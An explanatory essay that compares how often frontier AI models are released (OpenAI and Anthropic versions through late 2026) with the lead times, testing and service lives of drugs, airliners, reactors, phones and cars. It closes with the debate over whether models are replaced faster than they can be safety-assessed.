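# How often new AI models are released, compared with product generations in older industries

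## How often frontier models are released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable available when it is released. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models are the best-known examples. Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have each released a successor to a leading model about every two months. Drugs, airliners and nuclear reactors take many years to develop and then stay in use for years or decades. People who work on AI safety disagree about what this difference means, partly because they count different things.

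Here, a developer is the company that trains and releases a model. A version is any successor that the developer releases separately, such as GPT-5.5 after GPT-5.4. A generation is a product that its maker presents as a new design. A new generation of an AI model usually gets a new whole number, as with GPT-6 after GPT-5.

Developers make these models in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text and other data from very large collections. Further training then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at a task. Before release, the developer tests the model's abilities and behaviour, adds safeguards such as filters against dangerous requests, and reports the tests, risks and safeguards in a document called a system card. Outside evaluators sometimes test the model as well. The AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR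 all tested Claude Fable 5.2 before Anthropic released it in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Three lengths of time describe how fast a product turns over. The release interval is the time between consecutive releases in the same product line. The lead time runs from the start of development to first use by customers. The service life runs from that first use to withdrawal. These can differ a lot for a single model. Anthropic released a successor to Claude Opus 4 after 75 days but, according to its *Release notes* (2026), kept the model running for almost thirteen months.

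Comparisons between lead times and release intervals mean little. The decade or so it takes to develop a new drug is a lead time, so it can't be meaningfully compared with the two months between OpenAI's releases. Nor does the approval of several dozen new drugs a year in the United States show that the pharmaceutical industry moves faster than OpenAI. A sound comparison uses the same measure for both industries and stays within one product line.

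### The record since mid-2025

The table covers the two model lines with the longest run of clearly dated versions. Most of the dates and scores come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one capability score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The scale sets GPT-5 at 150. Brackets show Epoch's confidence interval, and a dash means no figure.

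| Version | Released | Days since previous version | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | | | |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | – | 150.0 (147.3–156.3) |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 98 | 149.8 (147.2–156.2) |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 Dec 2025 | 28 | 153.8 (151.2–160.3) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | 155.9 (153.8–164.1) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | 156.2 (153.7–163.8) |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | 158.6 (156.4–165.9) |
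| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 56 | 167 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 75 | – |
| **Anthropic** | | | |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | – | 143.1 (140.4–148.8) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 75 | 144.3 (141.7–150.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 111 | 149.6 (146.6–155.9) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | 73 | 155.6 (152.3–163.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | 70 | 156.3 (153.5–163.9) |
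| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 | 158.3 (154.6–165.9) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | 57 | 159 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 Sep 2026 | 60 | – |

The later rows come from other sources. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) gives the release date of GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios reported the release of GPT-6 Astra in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), and that model's score comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026). The score for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Reuters covered the last Opus release in *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026). For Opus 5, the table uses the day the ARC Prize Foundation reported its benchmark results in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Any other day in July would leave the Opus median between 70 and 73 days.

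The median interval is 56 days for OpenAI models and 70 days for Opus models. The means are 58 and 70 days, so no single long or short gap is responsible for the result. No interval in the table reaches four months, so the figure of "six to twelve months" between models, which still circulates, is out of date for successive versions.

These medians depend on which models count as part of the line. Excluding GPT-5.3-Codex, which is built mainly for programming, raises OpenAI's median to 75 days. Including GPT-6.1 Sol would lower it to 49 days. OpenAI released that model on 29 September 2026 and described its performance on complex tasks as close to Astra's (OpenAI, 2026). The median is about two months in either case, but the exact number deserves little weight.

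Anthropic's case is more complicated because Opus stopped being its top line in June 2026. On 9 June, the company released Claude Fable 5, which scored 161 on the ECI, ahead of Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for its apps, and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026). The intervals between these releases are 84 and 69 days, similar to those between Opus releases. Counting the releases in both lines together lowers the median interval to about 47 days.

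It can be unclear which date counts as a model's release. OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. It released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026 and opened it to programmers who build on its models a day later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Selected organisations may also get a model well before the public does. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were using Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix software faults before its public release.

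Developers also change models without giving them new numbers. In January and early February 2026, OpenAI adjusted how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasons before answering, in one case to reverse an accidental reduction. It updated the style of GPT-5.2 Instant, the fast variant of GPT-5.2, on 10 February and that of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May. Counting numbered versions therefore understates how often the product users see changes.

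### Whole generations take about a year

New generations are released much less often than new versions. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, GPT-5 almost 29 months later, and GPT-6 Astra about 13 months after that. Claude Opus 5 came about 14 months after Opus 4. If a new AI generation is the right counterpart to a new aircraft type, the interval for AI is a little over a year, six or seven times the interval between versions.

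The drop from 29 months to 13 overstates how much releases sped up, because part of it comes from how OpenAI names its models. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, and o3 already had an ECI score of 147.1, less than three points below GPT-5. OpenAI could have called o1 a new generation, which would have split the 29 months into two shorter intervals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap", as Axios reported, but no outside body decides when a model counts as a new generation. Aviation and nuclear regulators must decide whether a changed design needs a new approval, so the word "generation" carries less information in AI than it does in those industries.

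### How long a model stays ahead

Customers and evaluators may care less about when a developer replaces its own model than about when anyone surpasses it. Epoch AI measured this by tracking which model had the highest ECI score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. From then until June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, including that change, and the median model held it for about seven weeks. The longest lead after GPT-4's was o1's, at 98 days.

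Quite a few of those 17 changes were between models from the same company. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI released o1, and its o3-pro led for 58 days until GPT-5 came out. GPT-5 then led for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive variant that scored half a point higher. According to the website Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, the record has passed between companies 12 times since March 2023. Neuron Makers' *The crown changes hands monthly* (2026) counts claims to be the best model in the world, and finds roughly one a month across five companies from August 2025 to May 2026. Both are trackers' tallies and deserve little weight, though it makes sense that the second rate is higher, since companies claim the lead more often than they take it on any one measure.

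Epoch counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change of leader, and it notes that some leads ended on differences well inside the confidence intervals. It says that counting only statistically significant changes would lengthen several of the leads "moderately". At the end of the series, in June 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro still led with 161.3 points to Claude Fable 5's 161.0, so another third of a point for Fable 5 would have counted as an eighteenth change.

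November 2026 had one of the densest clusters of releases so far. TecAdmin (2026), a small technical website that compiled the vendors' own announcements, lists eight models from four companies in ten days:

- Claude Fable 5.2 and its restricted twin Mythos 5.2 on 9 November
- Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on 10 November and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November
- Alibaba's Qwen4-Max on 16 November
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November
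- Google's Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November

Fable 5.2, the first flagship in the cluster of eight releases, outscored the flagships that followed over the next nine days on the Intelligence Index. The AI benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis publishes this index, which is separate from the ECI. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. Neon scored 61, according to Google.

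Whether Carbon ever led depends on which release date is used. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* described Fable 5.2 as moving past Carbon, which Google had previewed to cyber defenders in late October. But Google made Carbon generally available only on 10 November, a day after Fable 5.2 came out. If models are counted from general availability, Carbon never held the lead and the tally has one fewer change.

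The cluster also does not establish that the whole industry is speeding up. Google's three Gemini 4 models in nine days fill different price and speed tiers of one generation, so they are closer to three trims of a car than to three successive cars. They do give the impression of acceleration, and Artificial Analysis (2026) headlined its item on Neon by saying that Google "continues to accelerate its release cadence". OpenAI's latest interval was 75 days, which is longer than its median.

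### How large the steps are

If a developer releases twice as often and each version improves half as much, the models get better at the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), some ways of plotting the data make progress look faster simply because releases are more frequent. The paper corrects for this by interpolating between releases, and three of its four measures still show that progress has sped up since 2023, apparently with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where automatic checking makes training easier, so the speed-up may not extend to other skills.

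Epoch AI, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts recent growth at the frontier at about 15 ECI points a year. Over OpenAI's median interval that gives

15 × 56 / 365 ≈ 2.3 points per version.

Over the Opus median of 70 days, it gives 2.9 points. The scores in the table show similar gains. OpenAI gained an average of 1.7 points per version from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and Anthropic gained 3.0 from Opus 4 to Opus 4.8. These gains are small compared with the uncertainty in any one score. Epoch's interval for GPT-5.5 is 9.5 points wide, about four times the average gain per version.

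The upper end of GPT-5's interval is 156.3, and GPT-5.5 was the first model in its line whose whole interval was above that, though only barely. The upper end of Opus 4's interval is 148.8, and Opus 4.6 was the first in its line whose whole interval was higher. By coincidence, both lines took 259 days to reach that point. Requiring no overlap is stricter than necessary, since two scores can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap, especially if the same benchmarks shift both in the same direction. Still, a single new version will often be hard to distinguish from its predecessor on overall capability, while the gap across a generation (17 points from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra) is far too large to be noise.

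Individual releases vary considerably around the average. GPT-5.1 scored slightly below GPT-5. Opus 4.6 gained almost six points on Opus 4.5 in 73 days, but Opus 4.7 gained less than a point on Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes the jumps from one leading model to the next as faster but smaller than they used to be. That is a fair summary of the trend, though it doesn't reliably predict how much a particular release will improve.

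Models with similar ECI scores can also differ greatly in particular abilities and habits. Opus 5 scored less than a point above Opus 4.8, but The Decoder reported that, on a test of factual accuracy, it answered more often when it was uncertain and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50 per cent. That rate is roughly how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not know the right one. Hindustan Times reported that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 per cent on a programming benchmark, up from 56.3 for Fable 5.1, released ten weeks earlier. A 2.3-point average is therefore not enough to judge whether a model is safe for a given use.

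### What developers disclose about lead times

Far less is public about how long each model takes to make. Developers announce release dates prominently but seldom say when work on a model began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research and large investments in training but gives no starting date. Outsiders cannot work out the development time from the computing power used in training either. Epoch labels its estimate for GPT-5 speculative and lists none for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 or for any Claude Opus model.

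The most useful clue is the knowledge cut-off, the date when a model's training data ends. A developer cannot train on material that does not yet exist, so at least the last part of training, and any testing of the finished model, must happen between the cut-off and the release. TecAdmin gives a cut-off of 18 May 2026 for GPT-6.2 Astra, six months before its release, and of June 2026 for Fable 5.2, about five months before its release. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a cut-off of May 2026 for Opus 5, only eight to twelve weeks before its release in late July.

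These windows are upper limits on the time for finishing and testing a model, and they do not show when the project started. A new version may be an older base model with further training, in which case it can inherit the older cut-off. The cut-off of GPT-6.2 Astra falls more than three months before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which is consistent with either a shared base or two models in preparation at once. Either way, work on the two versions overlapped. The 75 days between the releases therefore do not measure how long OpenAI spent building GPT-6.2 Astra or how long anyone tested it.

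Developers can also move a release date for reasons that have little to do with how long the work takes. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* reported that OpenAI responded to Google's Gemini 3 in early December 2025 by pausing projects outside its core business and trying to speed up development. GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December, 28 days after GPT-5.1 and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. That is hardly enough time to build a model from nothing, so OpenAI probably already had one well advanced and brought the launch forward, though the report doesn't specify which part of the remaining work it shortened.

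## How long drugs, airliners, reactors and phones take, and why

Makers of drugs, airliners and reactors file dated applications with regulators, so outsiders can measure their lead times far better than an AI developer's. A lead time can include design, testing, the regulator's review and construction. These stages often overlap, so their durations rarely add up to the total. Separating them still helps explain why a product is slow, since a decade might go mostly to monitoring patients in drug trials or to building a reactor.

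### Drugs

Drug development starts with finding a molecule that acts on a biological target and refining it. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010), in *How to improve R&D productivity*, estimate that this takes about four and a half years, followed by a year of formal safety tests in animals. Some animal tests can't be sped up because effects take time to appear in the animal's body. For a drug that patients will take for years, companies usually dose rodents for six months and another species for nine. A standard cancer study in rats lasts two years, though it can run alongside the human trials.

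The company then applies to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to test the drug in people, and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. In Phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a safe dose. In Phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work. In Phase 3, they typically compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients.

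The trade association BIO and its partners followed drugs through these stages in *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors* (2021), which covers 2011 to 2020. They give these averages:

- Phase 1 took 2.3 years, and 52.0 per cent of drugs went on to the next stage.
- Phase 2 took 3.6 years, and 28.9 per cent went on.
- Phase 3 took 3.3 years, and 57.8 per cent went on.
- The FDA's review took 1.3 years, and 90.6 per cent won approval.

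The chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches the market is therefore

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 ≈ 0.079,

or about one in thirteen. Most of the filtering happens in phase 2, where a drug that looked good in animals first has to help sick people. Adding the laboratory years gives a lead time of about 16 years, a little above the 10 to 15 that the industry usually quotes.

The FDA's review is a small part of this time. The agency takes 60 days to accept an application for a new molecule, then aims to decide on most of them within another 10 months, or 6 months for priority drugs. In June 2025 it announced vouchers that would cut the review of selected drugs to one or two months. Even that would save only about a year out of 16. But the FDA affects the schedule by much more than its review time, because companies design their trials to meet its standard of proof.

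The interval between drug releases is harder to determine because annual approval counts combine the products of many companies. The FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* reports 46 novel drug approvals in 2025, and SCI gives between 37 and 55 a year since 2021. Within a single line, Novo Nordisk won US approval for its diabetes drug liraglutide in January 2010 and for the successor, semaglutide, in December 2017, almost eight years later. Drugs have no fixed service life, and doctors have prescribed metformin, another diabetes drug, since the late 1950s.

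### Airliners

Boeing applied to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify the 787 in March 2003 and launched the programme in April 2004, when All Nippon Airways ordered 50. The aircraft first flew in December 2009, more than two years late. The FAA certified it in August 2011, and All Nippon received its first one the next month, seven years and five months after launch.

Designing and building the first aircraft took five years and eight months of that time, and flight testing took another 20 months. FAA engineers check designs and test plans throughout the programme, so the agency's review is not a separate stage. Much of the delay came from suppliers who delivered unfinished sections and from a joint between wing and body that Boeing had to reinforce.

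In flight tests, pilots stall the aircraft, shut down engines, land in crosswinds and fly through ice, heat and cold. Towards the end, they fly it much as an airline would, to show that its systems work reliably together. US rules require at least 300 hours of this if the engine type is new to certified aircraft, and 150 otherwise.

Engineers use fatigue tests to find cracks that appear only after many flights. Each flight pressurises the cabin and bends the wings, so they put a complete airframe in a rig and repeat those loads day and night. Boeing started this test on the 787 in September 2010 and planned to simulate up to three times as many flights as an aircraft would make in its life. The test takes years, and it was still running when airlines began flying the 787. US rules allow this as long as no aircraft in service has made more than half as many flights as the test airframe has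 completed.

The 777X is taking much longer, even though it is an existing aircraft enlarged and given new wings. Boeing launched it in November 2013 and originally planned the first delivery for 2020, according to Up in the Sky's *Lufthansa blijft maar wachten op nieuw vliegtuig* (2026). It first flew in January 2020. Almost seven years later, Boeing is still flying certification tests on the 777-9, the first model in the family, and plans to deliver it in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing books 300 commercial aircraft orders in 3Q2026* (2026). The lead time would then be at least 13 years.

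The FAA approves the 777X's certification flights in phases, and each approval lets the agency's own pilots and engineers take part, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA advances Boeing 777X certification as widebody nears commercial service*. Up in the Sky's *Boeing-CEO over 777X* (2026) reported in June 2026 that Boeing had finished phase 4B, although Military & Aerospace Electronics says the FAA had only recently approved it. Phase 5 comes next, followed by reliability flights and approval to fly long routes far from any airport. The FAA's administrator expected certification in early 2027. By September, some testing was likely to slip into 2027 because an engine seal still lacked certification, according to Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (2026).

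Testing the 777X takes seven years because Boeing has had to redesign parts and test again after finding faults, such as the broken engine-mounting parts that grounded the test aircraft in August 2024. Stricter oversight after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX slowed the work further. The delay is expensive for Boeing, which took a $4.9 billion charge on the programme in 2025, according to AviationPros' *Boeing Won’t Increase MAX Production Rate Again This Year, Ortberg Says* (2026).

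Boeing delivered its first 777 in 1995 and its first 787 in 2011, 16 years later. New versions of the same type come faster. The longer 787-9 followed the original 787 after almost three years, and the 787-10 came almost four years after that. Airliners commonly fly for 20 to 30 years.

### Reactors

In March 2002, Westinghouse applied to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to certify its AP1000 reactor design. The NRC certified it in January 2006. Westinghouse applied to amend the design in 2007, and the NRC approved the amended version at the end of 2011. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and run two AP1000s at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and got the licence in February 2012. Builders poured the first structural concrete for unit 3 in March 2013. The unit entered commercial operation on 31 July 2023, more than 21 years after Westinghouse first applied.

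Construction took more than ten of those years. The owners had expected unit 3 to be running in 2016, but the builders started before the detailed design was complete, prefabricated sections arrived late or faulty, and Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017. The first AP1000, at Sanmen in China, had a different regulator and still took more than nine years from first concrete to commercial operation in 2018. So the NRC can't be the main reason these plants took so long to build.

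The NRC has approved two versions of NuScale's small reactor, but neither has reached a customer. The company applied for certification of a 50-megawatt module at the end of 2016. The NRC's staff finished their safety evaluation in August 2020, but the commission did not publish the rule certifying the design until January 2023. The legal procedure took those last 29 months, during which NuScale had no new reactor test to complete. Before the rule came out, NuScale had already redesigned the module to produce 77 megawatts. It applied for approval of this version around the start of 2023 and got it in May 2025. The utilities behind its first planned US plant cancelled the project in November 2023 because costs were rising and there were too few buyers for the power.

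The US government has since set deadlines for reactor licensing. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, gives the NRC 18 months to decide on building and operating a new reactor and 12 months to decide on keeping an existing one running. POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that the NRC reviewed one plant's second licence renewal in under 12 months. A final rule of 3 November 2026 aligns hearings on contested applications with these deadlines, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) gives the limits as 18 months for the most complex cases, 12 for less complex ones and 6 for the simplest. Hearings will also start during the staff's technical review instead of after it.

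An 18-month limit would have taken a little over two years off the Vogtle licence if nothing else had changed, a modest saving out of 21 years. The saving depends on having people to do the reviews. In FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*, commissioner Bradley Crowell complains that the NRC is losing its most experienced staff.

New reactor designs also come years apart. The NRC certified the AP600 in December 1999 and its larger successor, the AP1000, six years later. A US reactor's first licence lasts 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. Some plants already have permission to run for 80 years.

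### Phones

Phones have the most regular release interval of these products. Apple put the iPhone 15, 16 and 17 on sale on 22 September 2023, 20 September 2024 and 19 September 2025, 52 weeks apart. Makers seldom publish development times, but two years is a reasonable estimate for a flagship, so teams must work on at least two models at once. A new phone also keeps much of the old one. The iPhone 14 used the same family of processor as the iPhone 13 and looked almost identical, and each new iPhone runs an operating system that older ones can also install.

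US regulators check little before a phone goes on sale. The Federal Communications Commission requires proof that the phone's radio stays within its assigned frequencies and that the user's body absorbs no more than a set amount of radio energy. Accredited private laboratories test the phones and private certification bodies issue the approval, usually within weeks. Battery safety depends largely on industry standards, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission intervenes after sale if a product proves dangerous. People often keep a phone for about three years, while Samsung and Google promise seven years of software updates for their flagship phones.

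Samsung released the Galaxy Note 7 on 19 August 2016 and halted sales two weeks later, after reports of fires. On 15 September, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a recall of about a million phones. By then Samsung had received 92 US reports of overheating batteries, 26 of them involving burns, according to CPSC's *Samsung Recalls Galaxy Note7 Smartphones* (2016). Bloomberg (2016) reported that Samsung told the agency the battery was slightly too big for its compartment, which pinched it and caused a short circuit.

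Samsung gave customers replacement phones with batteries from a different supplier, but some of those overheated too. It stopped production, and on 13 October the recall grew to all 1.9 million Note 7s in the United States. CPSC's *Samsung Expands Recall of Galaxy Note7 Smartphones Based on Additional Incidents* (2016) lists 96 reports of overheating, including 23 since the first recall. These totals don't fit the earlier 92, and the number of burns fell from 26 to 13, so the incident counts are unreliable, though the fault was real. After testing about 200,000 phones, Samsung concluded in January 2017 that the two suppliers' batteries had different defects, and that the first recall had addressed only one of them.

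Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 went from launch to final recall in 55 days, about as long as OpenAI's median release interval. It is less clear whether haste caused the failure. Both defects were in the batteries, and better inspection could have caught them without a longer product cycle. The replacement phones are better evidence that speed was a problem, because Samsung shipped them within weeks, before it understood the whole problem.

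### Cars

Chinese carmakers have more than halved their development times, even though safety failures in cars can kill people. Developing a new car in China now takes about 24 months, down from around 60, according to an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey cited in Wang (2026), *Quality and safety stressed as R&D cycle speeding up*. NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks* gives three to five years for established foreign makers and reports that 18 months could become the standard in China. Reuters' *How China's new auto giants left GM, VW and Tesla* reports that the average Chinese-brand electric or plug-in hybrid model sold in China is 1.6 years old, compared with 5.4 years for foreign brands. Established makers have usually redesigned their cars about every five years.

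Counts of new cars, like counts of new AI models, depend on what qualifies as new. Caixin's *Chinese Automakers’ Need for Speed Comes With a Price* (2026) reports 167 new models in China in 2025. A BYD executive counted 542 in the first five months of 2026, according to CafeF's *Ra mắt quá nhanh mà không qua kiểm nghiệm* (2026). He was presumably including facelifts and variants.

Much of the time saved came from construction and from working in parallel. One estimate in DW is that Renault would normally have needed 42 months to develop a new Twingo, much of it for tests across seasons, altitudes and corrosive conditions. Its team in China fixed problems while the tests were still running and finished in 21 months. McKinsey's *Automotive product development* estimates that starting earlier on moulds and dies, and using cheap temporary ones for test parts, saves one to four months. Carmakers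 also reuse software and electronics across models, and simulate more of the design before building anything.

Some companies apparently cut the tests too. The general manager of Beijing Hyundai said that some brands skipped tests and left customers to act as "test drivers", according to Yicai Global's *China Drafts Tighter Innovative Design, R&D Testing Rules for Cars* (2026). In October 2026 China's industry ministry acknowledged that some companies had released products without enough testing, according to CafeF. However, a J.D. Power survey that Wang cites found 231 problems per 100 new electric and hybrid cars in 2026, only five more than the year before. Almost 70 per cent of the problems concerned design, but owners of new cars haven't driven far enough to report worn-out parts.

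Regulators responded with surprise inspections and, on 10 October 2026, with draft rules on testing. Each new model would need at least 30,000 kilometres of reliability tests and a year or more of environmental tests covering two winters and one summer, according to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026). Companies could use simulation or a climate chamber only where these are at least as effective as road tests, according to Yicai Global. The rules would cover applications made from January 2027, and consultation on them ran until 10 November. Days after the draft came out, four authorities summoned more than 30 carmakers following reports of broken brake-pedal brackets, according to Global Times' *Four Chinese authorities urge over 30 major automakers to strengthen testing* (2026).

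The year of environmental tests would constrain carmakers much more than the mileage requirement. A team driving 1,000 kilometres a day would cover the proposed 30,000 kilometres in a month, but a company that wants to finish in 18 months would need test cars on the road by about month six to complete the year of tests. The mileage rule would also miss some durability faults. NDTV reports that batteries in some Aion cars failed after 150,000 kilometres, five times the proposed distance.

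Carmakers that develop cars quickly have a reasonable defense. Lu Fang, who chairs the Voyah brand, argues that a quickly developed car that has passed every required test shows efficiency. Geely's chairman, Li Shufu, told state television that he might refuse if someone asked him to slow down, but he has also warned against cutting test procedures. Carmakers can move fast without cutting tests if they save time in design and tooling. The draft rules would show whether they do, because they let carmakers speed up everything except testing.

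### Which delays money can remove

Drug companies can't shorten the time it takes to observe patients by spending more. Merck's painkiller Vioxx reached US patients in 1999. A later trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those on a placebo, and in the original analysis the difference appeared only after about 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004. Some statisticians dispute that the risk was delayed, but if it was, a one-year trial could have missed it however many patients it enrolled.

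Engineers can speed up some ageing when they know what causes it. A fatigue rig simulates decades of take-offs and landings in a few years. Reactor operators hang samples of vessel steel between the core and the vessel wall, where the samples receive more radiation than the wall and become brittle sooner. Carmakers can do a second round of winter testing in New Zealand in July. Drug companies sometimes win early approval by showing that a tumour shrinks, without waiting to see whether patients live longer. All of these methods rely on the substitute behaving like the real thing, and tumour shrinkage sometimes predicts survival poorly.

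The first Covid-19 vaccine shows how much a drug's development time can be shortened. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech eleven months later. The companies overlapped the trial phases and manufactured doses before they had results. So many people were catching the virus that a trial with about 43,000 participants produced the 170 cases in its main analysis within a few months. The FDA still wanted at least two months of safety data after the final dose for half of the participants. The eleven months do not include years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on the vaccine's technology.

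Construction, queues and paperwork can be shortened without losing evidence, as long as the same checks still happen. Better management or more staff could have reduced NuScale's 29-month wait for a rule, the delays to Vogtle's sections and the time taken to make a car's dies. These stages still have value, since inspectors find real defects during construction and public hearings can expose weak arguments. They account for most of the 21 years at Vogtle and most of the 787's lead time. The case that slowness is unavoidable is strongest for drugs, but even in drug trials some of the time goes on recruiting patients and raising money.

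### What corresponds to these delays in AI

Spending more money can shorten much of the time AI development takes. Research and programming correspond to design, while building data centres and running the training correspond to construction. But a finished model costs almost nothing to copy, whereas Vogtle's second new reactor took another nine months after the first. Developers may also have to wait for chips, or for computing time that another project is using.

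Developers can shorten much of the testing in the same way, by running thousands of copies of a model through a benchmark at once, much as a carmaker can send out more test cars. Adding human experts also helps up to a point, but their work is harder to speed up because they have to try out the model, read its output and argue about what it means.

Two kinds of AI test do require waiting, much as a drug trial has to wait for a disease to develop. The first is studies of people. A developer that wants to know whether a year of daily conversation with a model makes users lonelier or less skilled has to wait a year. The second is tests of long tasks in which each step depends on the one before. A model that will spend two weeks on a project needs something like a two-week test, and running a thousand copies produces more results, but not sooner.

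AI has no obvious counterpart to metal fatigue, because a model's parameters don't wear out with use. However, the conditions it is used in do change, as users find new purposes for it and attackers find new ways around its safeguards. A developer can anticipate some of these changes by hiring people to attack the model before release.

Most of the delays in older industries have nothing to do with how well anyone understands the product, so a two-month release interval doesn't by itself show that a developer skipped anything that needed a year. But it leaves no time to study one version for a year before the next arrives, unless the developer holds the next one back.

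The table compares the products. Where stages overlap, their durations do not add up to the lead time. Figures for a named product are examples, not industry averages.

| Product | Release interval | Lead time | Design | Testing | Regulator's review | Construction | Service life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drug, US | Almost 8 years (liraglutide to semaglutide) | About 16 years | About 4.5 years | About 1 year in animals, 9.2 in people | 1.3 years | Alongside trials | Often decades |
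| Airliner (Boeing 787) | 16 years between new types, 3–4 between versions | 7 years 5 months from launch | 5 years 8 months, with construction of the first aircraft | 20 months of flights; fatigue tests continue in service | Alongside design and testing | Within the design period | 20–30 years |
| Reactor (AP1000, Vogtle 3) | 6 years (AP600 to AP1000 certification) | Over 21 years from first application | Partly before the application; no separate figure | Alongside review and before start-up | Most of 2002–2012, for design and site | 10 years 4 months | 40-year licence, renewable |
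| Flagship phone | 1 year | Roughly 2 years | No public figure | No public figure | Usually weeks | Alongside testing | About 3 years with one owner |
| Car, Chinese maker | Average model on sale is 1.6 years old | About 2 years | No separate figure | At least 1 year under the draft rules | No separate figure | Tooling alongside design | Often 15 years or more |
| Car, established foreign maker | About 5 years | 3–5 years | No separate figure | Several seasons | No separate figure | Tooling mostly after design | Often 15 years or more |
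| Frontier model | About 2 months for versions, 13–14 for recent generations | Not public | Not public | Not public; final tests fit between data cut-off and release, 2–6 months in known cases | No US approval required | Training time not public | Almost 13 months (Claude Opus 4) |

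## The view that models are replaced before anyone can assess them

Some prominent people in AI conclude that developers should hold the next model back, or that governments should be able to make them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Finding out whether a model is safe takes a minimum amount of time, however much money a developer spends.
2. Developers now replace their models faster than that.
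3. Each new model has abilities that nobody has assessed.
4. Risk therefore builds up from one release to the next, unless developers slow down or have to pass an assessment before they release.

Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) at OpenAI, came close to stating all of this when he explained why he had signed an open letter in July 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his explanation in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Carroll expected new models that significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment "every couple of weeks". He worried that work to reduce those risks would fall behind, and that "margins for error will become increasingly small" under international competition. His estimate is reasonable for the industry as a whole, though a single developer takes about two months between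 releases.

The minimum time is much less clear. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Both are estimating how long researchers need to learn to make very capable models safe, not how long it takes to assess one model. A shortage of research time would call for slowing the whole field, but if each model needed, say, six months of testing, holding each one back for six months would be enough.

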